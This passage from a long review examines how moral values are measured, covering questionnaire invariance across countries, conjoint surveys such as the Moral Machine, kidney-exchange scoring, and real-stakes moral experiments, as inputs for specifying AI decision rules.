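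The loadings should also be the same. If they differ, the same difference in values produces a larger difference in answers in one country than in the other, just as the same rise in temperature is a larger number of degrees in Fahrenheit than in Celsius. A researcher might conclude that religion affects purity twice as much in one country, when the effect is the same in both and the items are twice as sensitive there.

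Finally, the intercepts should be the same. If they differ, people with identical values give different answers, just as the same room is at 20 degrees Celsius and 293 kelvin. Comparisons within each country still work, but comparisons of national averages do not. For example, one purity item describes the human body as a temple. If this is a familiar religious phrase in one country, people there might rate the item 1.2 points higher than people elsewhere who value purity equally. This would raise their average over six items by 0.2 points. Argentina and Ireland differ by only 0.09 on purity, so a single item of this kind could create or hide the whole difference.

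The original MFQ often fails at the first level. Curry and colleagues list the five-factor model's scores on a fit index for which researchers usually require at least 0.90: 0.88 in Italy, 0.83 in New Zealand, 0.78 in Turkey and 0.68 in both Sweden and Korea. De Buck and Pauwels (2023), in *Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale*, gave a Dutch translation of the 20-item short form to 1,496 students and did not find the five factors either. The review *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures* reports that the model also failed in a study of 27 countries. In each of the first nine countries analysed, the calculation gave a correlation above 1 between at least two factors, which is impossible and suggests that the model had more factors than the answers could support.

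By contrast, a large study by Doğruyol and colleagues, *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable* (2019), found the five factors in data from 30 societies, although the loadings differed. Atari and colleagues object that the study sorted these societies into just two groups, Western and non-Western. Such pooling may hide countries where the model fails.

The MFQ-2 did better when Atari and colleagues tested it on 3,902 people in 19 countries, about 205 in each. The six-factor structure fitted reasonably well everywhere, with a fit index of 0.896 for all the countries together. Exactly equal loadings and intercepts are hard to achieve across so many countries, so the team used a method that, by convention, allows up to 25 percent of them to differ. Almost all the loadings passed. Among the intercepts, 5 percent differed for care, 11 percent for proportionality, 17 percent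 for authority, 22 percent for equality, 25 percent (just inside the limit) for loyalty and 40 percent for purity. They conclude that researchers can compare countries on every foundation except purity, where they advise caution.

But purity also produced their largest cultural difference. The correlation between a country's scores and its cultural distance from the United States was 0.43 for purity and no more than 0.25 for any other foundation. The gap between Egypt and Ireland is probably real, because differing intercepts could explain it only if they shifted the six items by an average of 1.7 points on a five-point scale. Its size is uncertain, though, and small differences in purity scores between countries mean very little.

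Japanese participants had the lowest average of all 19 countries on five of the six foundations. They may care less about those five foundations, or they may be more reluctant to say that a statement describes them extremely well. Even a successful invariance test cannot separate these explanations, because a habit that lowers every answer by the same amount affects the scores in the same way as a difference in values.

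The new data also count against the common practice of combining care and fairness into a concern for individuals, and loyalty, authority and purity into a concern for the group. Atari and colleagues found two clusters of foundations only in Ireland, New Zealand and Peru, and the clusters in Peru were different. *Inspecting the factors of individualizing and binding moral value orientation*, which analysed answers from more than 1,000 trainee teachers in Ghana, supports the six foundations but not the two larger groups. Musa, Müller and Hopp (2026) have published a plan for a German test with about 1,200 people in *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany*.

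### Who answers the questions?

Psychologists most often study people they call WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic). Much of the evidence for the original MFQ came from visitors to an academic website who chose to answer moral questions in English. Even its early comparison of Eastern and Western cultures relied on these visitors, and people in South Asia who visit an English-language psychology website may not be typical of the region.

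The MFQ-2 team tested early drafts in India, Iran, Ecuador, China and the United States, and in the 19-country study they matched each sample to targets for age, gender and politics. This is an improvement, but PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* (2024) reports that the researchers note their results still come from people "who were educated enough to complete the surveys online". Participants in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa answered in English, which excluded anyone who speaks only a local language. In Iran, sanctions prevented the team from paying participants, and they stopped at 100 of the 200 they had planned.

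Tests of measurement invariance can show that the questions work the same way for online respondents in Cairo and Dublin, but the data still leave out people without internet access.

### What do the scores predict?

If a questionnaire measures values, its scores should help predict what people think about other matters. Atari and colleagues gave both versions of the MFQ and a range of other scales to 1,410 people, most of them American. On average, the MFQ-2 accounted for 37 percent of the variation in 30 other scores, compared with 30 percent for the original MFQ.

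These figures are respectable for psychology, but the other scores also came from questionnaires, and some of the questions overlap. For instance, authority on the MFQ-2 correlated at 0.76 with Schwartz's items on tradition, obedience, social order, respect and authority, which cover nearly the same thing.

Some of the other correlations are hard to explain by values. People with high scores for equality were also more likely to say that rewards should depend on merit (0.42), and psychopathy rose with both equality (0.32) and purity (0.43). This may be because some participants agree with almost any statement. Agreement raises the score on all 36 items of the MFQ-2, so this habit would create positive correlations between unrelated scales. It can't be the whole explanation, since care scores fell as psychopathy rose (−0.30).

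There is less evidence about particular judgements. Atari and colleagues cite a study in which the original MFQ predicted people's positions on disputed political issues in the United States after allowing for ideology, age, gender, religious attendance and interest in politics. Other studies have linked MFQ scores to voting, charitable giving and reluctance to accept vaccines. In Iran, however, adding the MFQ to a ten-item personality test only slightly improved predictions of belief in conspiracy theories about COVID-19. Results like these describe tendencies across many people and are a poor basis for predicting one person's verdict on one case.

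### What questionnaires offer a specification

These questionnaires are most useful to developers as a vocabulary of moral concerns. A committee of secular professionals writing rules for software that assigns nurses to patients might not think of modesty, and a list that includes purity would remind them to ask about it. But no single list is safe to use alone. Atari and colleagues name honesty, liberty, honour and ownership among the foundations that other researchers have proposed but that still lack measures valid across cultures. A developer who treated the six foundations as a complete account of human values would therefore not instruct an AI system to tell the truth.

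Questionnaires also show roughly how groups differ. In the 19 countries, people on the political left tended to score higher on care and equality, and people on the right on the other four foundations. *Morality as cooperation, politics as conflict* found that conservatism was associated with respect for authority in American, Danish, Dutch and international samples. Describing moral differences by country would be misleading, because Atari and colleagues found that scores varied more between religious groups than between nations, and people within one country also disagree widely. In New Zealand, the standard deviation for equality was 1.02 points, larger than most of the differences between national averages. An AI system that attributed the average New Zealand values to every New Zealander would misrepresent many of them.

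Using the scores as weights would also be a mistake. In all 19 countries, people scored higher on care than on equality, but this does not show that they would put care first when the two conflict. Several equality items state that everyone should have about the same income, while the care items praise compassion. Milder statements about equality would have produced higher scores, even if people's values were the same.

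These questionnaires don't require respondents to give up one value for another. Someone who strongly agrees both that we should care for people who suffer and that people should get what they have earned will score high on care and proportionality. A researcher can't tell from these scores whether he would give the next available liver to a heavy drinker who is close to death or to a healthier patient who has never drunk. To learn that, the researcher would have to describe the two patients and ask him to choose.

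## Can people's choices between cases be turned into a decision rule?

If a man gives a donor liver to a patient who has never drunk rather than to a heavy drinker, that one choice doesn't reveal his reason. He may disapprove of drinking, or he may expect the liver to last longer in a healthier body. Researchers separate such reasons with a conjoint experiment, a survey in which people choose between options whose attributes vary at random. The heavy drinkers in such a survey are as likely as the other patients to be young or close to death. If people choose the heavy drinkers less often, the cause must be the drinking or something people infer from it.

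The usual summary of the answers is the average marginal component effect (AMCE). This is the change in the chance that people choose an option when one attribute changes, averaged over the other attributes. Suppose a survey describes patients only by age and drinking, and half of them are young. People choose young non-drinkers 80 percent of the time and young drinkers 50 percent, a difference of 30 points. For old patients, the figures are 45 and 25 percent, a difference of 20 points. The AMCE of drinking is then −25 points. A survey with mostly old patients would give more weight to the smaller difference, so the AMCE could change even if people's opinions stayed the same.

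The AMCE also averages over people, which can hide what most of them prefer. If six people in ten choose older patients over younger ones 55 percent of the time, and the other four always choose the younger patient, then the younger patient is chosen 67 percent of the time and the older one 33 percent. This gives an AMCE of 34 points in favour of youth, although the majority slightly favours older patients.

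### The Moral Machine

The best-known conjoint experiment on a moral question is about driverless cars. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions by visitors to a website launched in June 2016. The visitors came from 233 countries and territories and could use the site in any of ten languages. Each dilemma showed a car that could not avoid killing someone, and the visitor decided whom it should spare. In one, the car could continue and kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who were crossing against the signal, or swerve and kill the man, woman and boy inside it.

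A session had 13 dilemmas. One was entirely random, and the other twelve were two on each of six attributes: species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status. The website also randomly varied whether sparing a group required the car to swerve, whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. This gave about 26 million possible dilemmas. No visitor could judge more than a tiny fraction of them, but the pooled answers were enough to estimate the effects of all nine factors.

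The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The effect of age was 0.49, so visitors choosing between young and old spared the young about three times in four. They also favoured women over men, athletes over overweight people and executives over homeless people, but less strongly. Among single characters, the baby, the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman ranked highest, and the criminal ranked below the dog.

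Awad and colleagues calculated the nine effects separately for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, then grouped countries with similar results into three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, the Eastern cluster includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster consists mainly of Latin America and places with some French influence. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster. In the Southern cluster, the preference for humans over pets was weaker, and the preferences for women and for fit people were strong. Respondents in countries with more economic inequality also treated rich and poor characters more unequally.

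These visitors chose to take part and were not sampled to represent their countries. Awad and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that the results follow known cultural patterns. For example, countries that were culturally further from the United States also tended to differ more from it in their moral preferences, with a correlation of 0.49. This is good evidence that the differences between countries are not random, but weaker evidence that the visitors resemble the rest of their country's population, since people who enjoy online dilemmas might differ from their neighbours in the same way everywhere. The dilemmas also left out any uncertainty about who was a child and who would die.

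### From choices to weights

Knowing the average effect of each attribute is not quite enough to make a decision rule, which must also combine the attributes of a particular pair of patients. The Bradley-Terry model, originally a way of rating players from the results of their contests, does this. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, apply it to kidney patients in this form:

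ln[P(A)/P(B)] = w₁(A₁ − B₁) + w₂(A₂ − B₂) + … + wₙ(Aₙ − Bₙ)

P(A) and P(B) are the chances that a person chooses patient A or patient B. Each bracket is the difference between the patients on one attribute, and each *w* is the weight of that attribute. The sum is a score in favour of A. The chance of choosing A is 1/(1 + e^(−score)), so both choices are equally likely when the score is zero.

Suppose a kidney would give patient A 10 more years of life than patient B, but B has two more dependants than A. If each year has a weight of 0.1 and each dependant a weight of 0.4, the score is 10 × 0.1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2, and the model predicts that people choose A 55 percent of the time. If B had three more dependants than A, the score would be −0.2 and the prediction would fall to 45 percent.

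A researcher works in the opposite direction, using a computer to find the weights that make people's choices most probable. To turn those weights into a rule, someone must also decide how to use the resulting scores, a step that is easy to overlook. If a hospital always gives the kidney to the patient with the higher score, A gets it every time, even though people would have chosen B 45 percent of the time.

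### Changing a kidney exchange

Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, used this approach to go from a survey to a working algorithm. A kidney exchange serves patients who have a willing donor with an incompatible kidney. Two patients can swap donors if each patient's donor is compatible with the other patient. Large exchanges use algorithms to find the best set of swaps because there are far too many combinations for a person to check.

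The researchers first asked 100 people to name four attributes that a kidney policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. People named age 80 times as an attribute to consider and 10 times as one not to consider. The counts were 53 and 5 for health-related behaviour, such as diet and drug use, and 44 and 9 for general health. The researchers kept these three and dropped the fourth, dependants, which had 18 and 5. The instructions had given age as an example, which probably increased its lead. People also listed only what came to mind, so a low count is not evidence that they would have rejected an attribute if asked about it.

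Next, 289 other people chose between hypothetical patients who were 30 or 70 years old, drank rarely or heavily before their diagnosis, and had either skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem. Everyone judged all 28 possible pairs of these eight kinds of patient. Freedman and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model to convert the 8,092 answers into a score for each kind of patient, with the highest set at 1.

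| Age | Drinking | Other illness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Rare | None | 1.000 |
| 30 | Rare | Skin cancer in remission | 0.236 |
| 30 | Heavy | None | 0.103 |
| 70 | Rare | None | 0.070 |
| 30 | Heavy | Skin cancer in remission | 0.036 |
| 70 | Rare | Skin cancer in remission | 0.024 |
| 70 | Heavy | None | 0.011 |
| 70 | Heavy | Skin cancer in remission | 0.003 |

In this version of the model, a patient's chance of being chosen is their own score divided by the sum of the two scores. The first patient should therefore be chosen over the second 1/(1 + 0.236) = 81 percent of the time. The logarithms of these scores correspond to the weighted sums in the earlier formula, so we can use them to check whether fixed weights are good enough. Being 70 lowers the logarithm by 2.2 to 2.7, whatever the patient's drinking and health. Heavy drinking lowers it by 1.8 to 2.3, and cancer by 1.1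 to 1.4. Three fixed weights would therefore reproduce the group's choices fairly well.

The meaning of the scores is less clear. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) objects that if people choose a young patient over an old one 90 percent of the time, it doesn't follow that helping the young patient is nine times as valuable. Almost everyone would choose to save 101 people over 100, but the difference between the outcomes is small.

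Freedman and colleagues limited this problem by using the scores only to break ties. Their algorithm first finds the largest number of transplants that the exchange can arrange. Among the sets of swaps that achieve this number, it then picks the one with the highest total score. For example, suppose two patients with blood type B have donors of type A, and only one patient of type A has a donor of type B. Only one of the B patients can receive a transplant, and the algorithm picks the one with the higher score. It never gives up two transplants for one high-scoring patient, because the survey did not cover such trades.

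The team tested the algorithm in 20 simulations of five years each. The original and new algorithms both matched about 62 percent of the pairs. The original matched all eight kinds of patient at about the same rate, but the new one matched the highest-scoring kind nearly twice as often as the lowest. The change mostly affected pairs whose blood types made them hard to match, such as those with a type O patient. Other pairs usually had enough donors, so priority made little difference to them.

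In another test, the researchers kept the order of the patients but replaced the scores with almost equal ones, from 1 down to 0.993. The results hardly changed. This largely answers the objection about value for this algorithm, because its results depend almost entirely on the order. A rule that weighed two patients of one kind against three of another would depend heavily on the size of the scores. Freedman and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept and advise against using their weights in a real exchange. Medical experts and other people with a stake in the outcome would need to help set the weights for that.

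### A simulated vote

Freedman's scores represent the public as a single decision-maker. Noothigattu and colleagues instead built a model of each person and combined the models as if those people were voting, an approach now called virtual democracy. They used 18,254,285 Moral Machine choices by 1,303,778 people to estimate each person's weights for 23 features, including the number of victims of each type and whether the victims were crossing legally. Their model resembles Bradley-Terry but uses the normal distribution to convert a score into a probability.

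A car about to crash has no time to evaluate more than a million models. The team therefore averaged everyone's weights in advance, so that the car would only need to score its options with the average weights and take the highest-scoring one. They also proved that the choice of voting rule hardly matters under this model, because the option with the highest average score wins, or ties for first place, under any rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike, and never penalises an option for gaining support. Many common rules meet these conditions, including counting first choices and the Borda count, which gives an option more points the higher each voter ranks it.

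To test the shortcut of averaging the models, the researchers compared it with a simulated vote that drew on the individual models. The two methods picked the same winner in 98.2 percent of 3,000 test cases with two options, and in 95.1 percent of cases with ten. This shows that averaging the models gives nearly the same result as polling them, but the test didn't measure whether the real people would have agreed with either result.

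The models of individual visitors may be inaccurate because each visitor made only about 14 choices. When the team simulated voters with known weights, the method found the right winner 84.3 percent of the time with 30 choices per voter and 92.4 percent with 100. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) notes that individual models based on so few answers have low accuracy, and that grouping respondents by country gives better results. Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the error to cancel out in the average. Random errors will cancel out, but a mistake that many hurried visitors make in the same direction will remain.

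The simulated vote also differs from an ordinary election because a model can split its vote. Suppose two people lean slightly towards option A, with scores of 0.2, and a third strongly prefers B, with a score of −2. In an ordinary election, A wins by two votes to one. In the simulation, the first two each give A about 58 percent of a vote and the third gives it 2 percent, so A gets 39 percent of the total and loses. Averaging the scores also favours B. Both methods give strong preferences more weight, which some people would welcome, but a strong score may only mean that someone answered consistently. A person who follows a crude rule such as "always save women" would then have more influence than one who finds the cases difficult.

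More answers from fewer people may be a better basis for a decision rule. Noothigattu and colleagues describe a later project with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that distributes donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees who knew the work well. Many answered as many as 100 questions, and the resulting models correctly predicted about 90 percent of their choices between pairs.

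### When people may choose equal treatment

Visitors to the Moral Machine could not answer that a victim's age or gender should make no difference. Bigman and Gray (2020) tested whether this had affected the results in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how cars should be programmed, with a separate question for each attribute. About half had to choose which group the car should save, and their answers closely matched the Moral Machine's. Because the samples were close to representative, this match suggests that the original effects did not come only from the Moral Machine's unusual visitors.

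The other half could also answer that the car should treat both groups equally, and most did for every attribute except the number of lives. For gender, 87.7 percent of those who had to choose would save women, but 97.9 percent of those with the third option preferred equal treatment. About 80 percent chose to treat children and elderly people equally. In a further study, 89.9 percent preferred a car that considered only features of the situation, such as the number of people at risk, over one that also considered personal features.

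In their reply to Bigman and Gray, the Moral Machine researchers pointed out that the word "kill" appeared in the first two options but not in the third. The equal option would look less attractive if it said that the car should kill children and elderly people indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray had tried a less favourable wording, in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equality fell by 16 to 27 points on half of the questions, but 92.6 percent still wanted cars to ignore gender and 84.7 percent wanted them to ignore status. The wording therefore explains only part of the preference for equality.

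The reply also argued that visitors who wanted cars to ignore age could have done so themselves by deciding on some other basis. If half of the visitors had done this and the rest had always spared the young, the effect of age would have been 0.50, almost exactly the experiment's result. A large effect is therefore compatible with substantial support for equality. But if 80 percent had ignored age, the effect could not have exceeded 0.20. Either the two groups of participants had different views, or many people who support equality as a policy still favour the child when they see the particular victims.

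After making their 13 choices, 585,531 Moral Machine visitors used sliders to show how much each attribute should matter, with the middle of each slider meaning equal treatment. Visitors still favoured humans, larger numbers, the young and people crossing legally. For gender and fitness, the most common answer was equal treatment, in line with the weak effects in the dilemmas. The sliders clearly conflicted with the dilemmas only on social status, where visitors had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas but chose equal treatment on the slider. However, each slider started at an estimate of the visitor's preference based on the choices just made, which may have discouraged people from moving it far.

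### Attributes that people want to exclude

The conflict over status shows why a designer should ask whether an attribute ought to count before measuring how much it counts. Bigman and Gray suggest imagining a Moral Machine that made people choose between Black and white victims. The answers might well reveal racial bias, but this would not mean that people wanted racist cars. Freedman and colleagues used their first survey to guard against this problem. Most participants did not consider race an acceptable basis for priority, so the researchers left it out of the patient descriptions and the algorithm could not learn to use it.

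Leaving an attribute out of an algorithm may not stop it from disadvantaging a group. If heavy drinking is more common in one group, for example, a penalty for drinking will disadvantage that group. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) raises a more basic objection. If researchers omit race because using it would be wrong, they have made an ethical choice themselves, and the resulting rule is no longer based only on what people prefer. The objection is correct, but it applies to every survey, since someone has to decide what to ask. Freedman's method at least lets the public take part in that decision.

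The answer can also depend on the decision. Most of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted cars to ignore age, while age was by far the most popular criterion in Freedman's kidney survey. The example in the instructions may explain part of the difference, but there are also good reasons to treat the cases differently. A young patient may get many more years from a kidney, and a hospital has time to check whether that is likely. A list of acceptable attributes for transplants would therefore be a poor guide for cars. German guidelines from 2017 prohibit any distinction by personal features such as age in unavoidable crashes, and Awad and colleagues accept that policymakers may keep such a rule even if the public prefers to spare children.

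### Do the weights describe how people decide?

A model can predict people's choices without describing how they reach them. Suppose one doctor weighs life-years against dependants, as in the transplant example, while another always chooses the patient with more dependants and uses life-years only to break ties. If the patients in a survey differ by several dependants and only a few years of life, the two doctors will make nearly the same choices. But suppose patient A would gain 20 more years of life than patient B, and B has one more dependant. The first doctor's weights give A a score of 1.6 and an 83 percent chance of being chosen, while the second doctor would always choose B. A rule based on the survey would misrepresent the second doctor in cases like this one, which the survey did not include.

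Noothigattu and colleagues assumed that weights add up partly because this made it practical to calculate them for over a million people. They recognise that a richer model would need new methods. Adding weights excludes absolute limits, such as a refusal to let any number of advantages outweigh a violent crime. A designer can look for such limits by including pairs of cases with extreme differences, and by checking the model against choices not used to estimate its weights.

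Researchers can also check the weights learned from people's choices by asking people how they decided. Keswani and colleagues asked the participants who finished all five sessions of their kidney study to rank the attributes and describe their strategy in their own words. These reports did not always match the learned weights. Either could be wrong, because people may not know what influences them, and choices contain errors. On average, participants changed their answer to a repeated pair 6 to 20 percent of the time. A hospital could show participants the cases where the weights and the explanations lead to different decisions, and ask which decision they would defend to the patient who does not get the kidney.

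## Do people act on the moral judgements they report?

The answers people gave in the surveys of transplant priorities did not affect who received a kidney. When people judge imaginary cases, their mistakes have no consequences, and they can describe themselves as kinder or firmer than they are. To find out how far people act on their answers, researchers have to give them choices that affect someone, or that participants believe affect someone.

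### Real victims

*Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018) compared what people did in a moral dilemma with what others said they would do. Each of 192 students entered a laboratory at Ghent University and saw two cages connected to an electroshock machine, one with five mice in it and the other with one. The experimenter explained that in 20 seconds the five mice would receive a very painful but non-lethal shock, unless the student pressed a button to send the current to the single mouse instead. The machine never delivered a shock, but the students learned this only afterwards. Another 83 students read a description of the dilemma and said what they would do.

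Of those who read the description, 34 percent said they would leave the button alone, but only 16 percent of those in the laboratory did so. People therefore gave more utilitarian responses when the choice was real, although Greene's dual-process theory would predict fewer, since live animals should arouse more emotion than imaginary ones.

All the students had also rated ten hypothetical dilemmas. Those who found the utilitarian option more acceptable were more likely to say they would press the imaginary button, with an odds ratio of 2.14 (a ratio of 1 would mean no relationship). For pressing the real button in the laboratory, the ratio was 1.35, and its difference from 1 could easily be due to chance. Students with a stronger utilitarian preference did feel less doubt and discomfort in the laboratory, and if they pressed the button, they pressed it sooner. Psychopathy correlated with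 utilitarian ratings of the hypothetical dilemmas, as in earlier research, but had no clear relationship with pressing the real button.

Some students suspected that no shocks would follow. On average they were 55 percent sure of this, though only 12 were certain. Leaving out the sceptics did not change the results. Suspicion should make a laboratory choice more like an imaginary one, so it is unlikely to explain why the two kinds of choice differed.

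The finding about prediction is less certain than the difference between 34 and 16 percent. Evans and Brandt (2019), in *Comparing the Effects of Hypothetical Moral Preferences on Real-Life and Hypothetical Behavior*, pointed out that a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in another don't show that the groups differ. When they tested the difference directly, it was not significant. Bostyn and Roets (2019), in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, accepted the point but replied that, with so few students, this test had less than a 50 percent chance of detecting even a medium-sized difference. The hypothetical answers predicted poorly what students did with the mice, but it remains unclear whether they predict real choices any worse than imaginary ones.

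Plunkett and Greene also criticised the study, arguing that trolley dilemmas are meant to explain why the same people judge the switch and the footbridge differently, and that predicting which people will act is a separate task. Colman, Gold and Pulford, in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, noted that they had run trolley problems with real stakes several years earlier. In one, participants decided how to distribute donated meals for children. Bostyn and Roets think that withholding a donated meal differs too much from inflicting pain for the results to be comparable.

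Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang (2019) defended hypothetical dilemmas by arguing that few people ever face such a decision, but everyone judges those who do. Their argument seems right for many value specifications. A hospital that surveys the public about transplants wants to know what people would accept from it, which is different from what each of them would do if they were alone in a room and had 20 seconds to decide whether to press a button.

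Bostyn's group later ran a similar experiment with people instead of mice. In Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues (2025), *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, 794 participants chose whether to let two volunteers receive a painful but safe electric shock or redirect it to a third. This time the shocks were real. The paper reports that hypothetical answers "moderately" predicted the choices, but Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest" in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*. The volunteers' gender did not significantly affect the choices, whereas visitors to the Moral Machine had favoured women.

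The participants then watched the shocks and faced the same choice again. About a third switched, mostly to spread the pain more evenly. One "consciously decided to do the opposite" of the first choice. Others thought that two people suffering together could comfort each other, or wanted to leave the matter to fate. A rule that scores each case separately, as the transplant models do, would give the same answer both times because it ignores who has already suffered.

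*Consequential Ethical Dilemmas* (Dickinson, 2026) used money instead of pain. Its 301 participants saw a trolley heading for some bags and could divert it towards a different number of bags. Each bag stood for another participant's $1 bonus, and one of the 15 scenarios, picked at random, determined who lost money. The same people had answered life-and-death trolley dilemmas online four to five years earlier. Those who had chosen the smaller loss every time in the earlier study were 13 percentage points more likely to do so again with real money. That is a respectable result after so long, although a dollar is a low stake. Bostyn's group also published a replication of the mouse study in 2025, and Dickinson describes the results of the work with mice as mixed. Together, these experiments suggest that hypothetical answers are related to conduct, but too weakly to predict what one person will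 do.

### The price of a shock

Participants in these dilemmas had nothing to gain, whereas many real temptations to harm others involve profit. Crockett and colleagues (2014) therefore asked people to trade money against pain. According to *Modeling Morality in 3‐D*, participants are randomly assigned to be a Decider or a Receiver. The Decider repeatedly chooses between more money with more shocks and less money with fewer shocks. The Decider always gets the money, but the shocks would go to the Decider in some trials and to the Receiver, an anonymous stranger, in others.

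Researchers summarise the choices with a harm-aversion parameter, κ (kappa). In its simplest form the model is:

ΔV = (1 − κ)Δm − κΔs

P(choosing more shocks) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γΔV))

Δm is the extra money in the more painful option, Δs is the number of extra shocks, and ΔV is how attractive that option is overall. At κ = 0, the Decider will accept any number of shocks for a profit. As κ approaches 1, the Decider will give up more and more money to prevent a single shock. γ measures how consistently the Decider picks the option with the higher value, and when it is near zero, the choices are close to random.

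The Decider is indifferent when ΔV is zero, so κ/(1 − κ) is the price of one shock in pounds. Suppose a woman refuses £5 for 10 extra shocks to a stranger but accepts £8. Her price per shock is between 50p and 80p, so κ is between 0.33 and 0.44. Offers of £6 and £7 would narrow the range. People sometimes make inconsistent choices, so a computer fits κ and γ to the whole series, as it does with the weights for kidney patients. Fitting the two kinds of trial separately gives one κ for the person's own pain and another for the stranger's.

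For example, if her κ is 0.40 for herself and 0.50 for the stranger, she needs 67p to accept a shock herself and £1 to let the stranger receive one. An offer of £8 for 10 shocks has a value of 0.60 × 8 − 0.40 × 10 = 0.8 when the shocks are hers, and 0.50 × 8 − 0.50 × 10 = −1 when they are the stranger's. With γ = 1, she accepts 69 percent of such offers in the first case and 27 percent in the second.

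In 2014, Crockett and colleagues found that people, on average, gave up more money to spare a stranger from harm than to spare themselves, which psychologists call hyperaltruism. A later experiment, *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, extended the model of people's choices to account for their stronger reaction to losses than to gains. The extended model correctly predicted 84 percent of choices in one study and 85 percent in another.

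The parameter κ describes a trade-off in one setting, and its size depends on the units of money. A woman who wants £1 per shock has a κ of 0.50 if the researcher counts money in pounds and 0.99 if he counts it in pence. *Oxytocin restores context-specific hyperaltruistic preference* estimates κ separately for gaining money and for losing it, and treats the extra concern for strangers as specific to a context.

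People also avoid shocking a stranger more than themselves when the shocks are only imagined. In *Prosocial Behavior Is Associated With Transdiagnostic Markers of Affective Sensitivity*, participants picked the option with fewer shocks in 46 percent of trials when a stranger would suffer and in 37 percent when they would suffer themselves. But FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012), in *What we say and what we do*, ran real and hypothetical versions of a similar choice, and Bostyn and colleagues report that people were more willing to hurt others for money in the real one. A survey might therefore correctly show that people care more about a stranger's pain than their own, but overstate how much they would pay to prevent the stranger's pain.

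### Giving from duty and giving for results

Economists have long studied selfish and generous behaviour with games played for real money. In the dictator game, one player receives a sum such as $10 and decides how much to give to an anonymous stranger. In the ultimatum game, the stranger can reject the offer, leaving both players with nothing, so a generous offer may come from fear of rejection. In a public goods game, players contribute to a shared fund that grows and is then divided equally, which tests whether they will cooperate when they could profit from others' contributions without contributing themselves.

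A gift in the dictator game shows that the giver is willing to lose money, but not why. She may want the stranger to have the money, or she may think she ought to share whether or not it does any good. Daniel Chen and Martin Schonger devised a method to distinguish these motives. Each player writes down a donation and seals it anonymously in an envelope. A public random device then determines whether the experimenters open the envelope and carry out the decision or shred it unread. If they shred it, the stranger gets a fixed amount, whatever the player wrote. The players know the chance of shredding before they decide.

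A player who cares only about results should give the same amount however likely the envelope is to be opened. Her decision matters only if it is opened, so she should write down what she would want in that case. A player who cares only about duty should also give the same amount, since shredding the envelope doesn't change what she decided. But a player with both motives should give more when the envelope is less likely to be opened, because following her duty then costs her less on average.

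Suppose that a player would give $2 if she thought only about results and $5 if she thought only about duty. Her dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance from each amount, and the results count only with probability π, the chance that the envelope is opened. She then chooses the donation *d* that minimises

π(d − 2)² + (d − 5)²

which is d = (2π + 5)/(π + 1). If the decision is certain to take effect, she gives $3.50. If the chance is one in ten, she gives $4.73. The direction of the change also shows where her duty lies. If she gave less as the chance fell, her sense of duty would be asking for less than her concern for results.

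In an early draft, Chen and Schonger report that donations were 50 to 85 percent more generous when decisions were unlikely to take effect, and estimate from their model that duty makes up 40 to 58 percent of moral decision-making. The change in donations is good evidence that people care about more than the money each player ends up with, but weaker evidence that they act from duty. Shredding the envelope removes the incentive to impress the experimenter, but a player may still enjoy thinking of herself as generous, which costs her less when she will probably keep the money. She may also want the stranger to receive a certain amount on average, which would require a larger donation as the chance of it taking effect falls.

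To save money or spare people pain, researchers running other experiments with real stakes often ask for many choices and carry out only one, picked at random, as Dickinson did. If this result means that people are more generous when a decision will probably not count, such experiments may make them look kinder than they would be if every choice took effect.

### Ambiguity as an excuse

People can also use doubt about the facts as an excuse not to give. In decision research, a choice involves risk when the odds are known and ambiguity when they are not. In *Ambiguity and Excuse-Driven Behavior in Charitable Giving*, Garcia, Massoni and Villeval (2019) studied laboratory donations in which either the cost to the donor or the benefit to the charity was ambiguous.

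A fall in donations would not prove that people were making excuses, since many people dislike ambiguity for its own sake. If a gift could provide anywhere from $2 to $18 of help, someone who dislikes ambiguity will value it at less than a guaranteed $10 of help in any comparison. Someone looking for an excuse will value it even less when refusing to give leaves her with more money, and only this extra discount is evidence of an excuse.

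Garcia and colleagues concluded that people use ambiguity strategically, to give less without feeling guilty. People did this more when the cost of the donation was ambiguous than when its benefit was. The effect was about as large under risk, when people knew the odds. Someone who infers values from donations could therefore judge the same person generous or mean, depending on how clearly a charity describes what it does.

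### Morality outside the laboratory

Few people ever decide who gets an electric shock. *Morality in everyday life* (Hofmann, Wisneski and colleagues, 2014) examined the moral situations people do meet, using experience sampling, in which researchers contact people at random moments and ask what has just happened to them. The researchers signalled 1,252 adults in the United States and Canada five times a day for three days. Each time, participants reported whether they had done, received, witnessed or heard about a moral or immoral act.

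Unlike trolley cases, which treat each decision in isolation, these reports show how one act affects the next. They gave evidence of moral contagion, in which people who are treated well become more likely to behave well themselves, and of moral licensing, in which people who do a good deed feel free to behave worse later. Being treated well or badly had the strongest effect on people's happiness, while doing good or bad things had the strongest effect on their sense of purpose.

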